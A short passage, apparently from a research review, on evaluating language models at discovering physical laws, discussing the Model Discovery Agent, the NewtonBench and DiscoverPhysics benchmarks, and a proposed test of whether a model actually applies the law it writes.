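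*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) limits its hypotheses to a stated class of mechanistic models. It scores them on how well they predict new experiments, rather than on whether a formula matches the hidden one. These predictions can reveal that a law is wrong if the new experiments differ enough from the old ones. Otherwise, a flexible but wrong formula with well-fitted constants can still predict the results accurately, as GPT-5.5's low prediction errors in DiscoverPhysics illustrate.

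A language model that writes the correct law may still not use it when it predicts numbers itself. NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics run the submitted law as a program, so the model does not have to carry out the calculation. In the 2025 orbital test, models had to give the numbers but not the law. Researchers could check whether a model uses the law it writes by asking the same model for a formula and, in a separate session without code, for a few predictions at widely spaced distances. If the formula was right but the predictions did not follow it, the model would have inferred the law without applying it.
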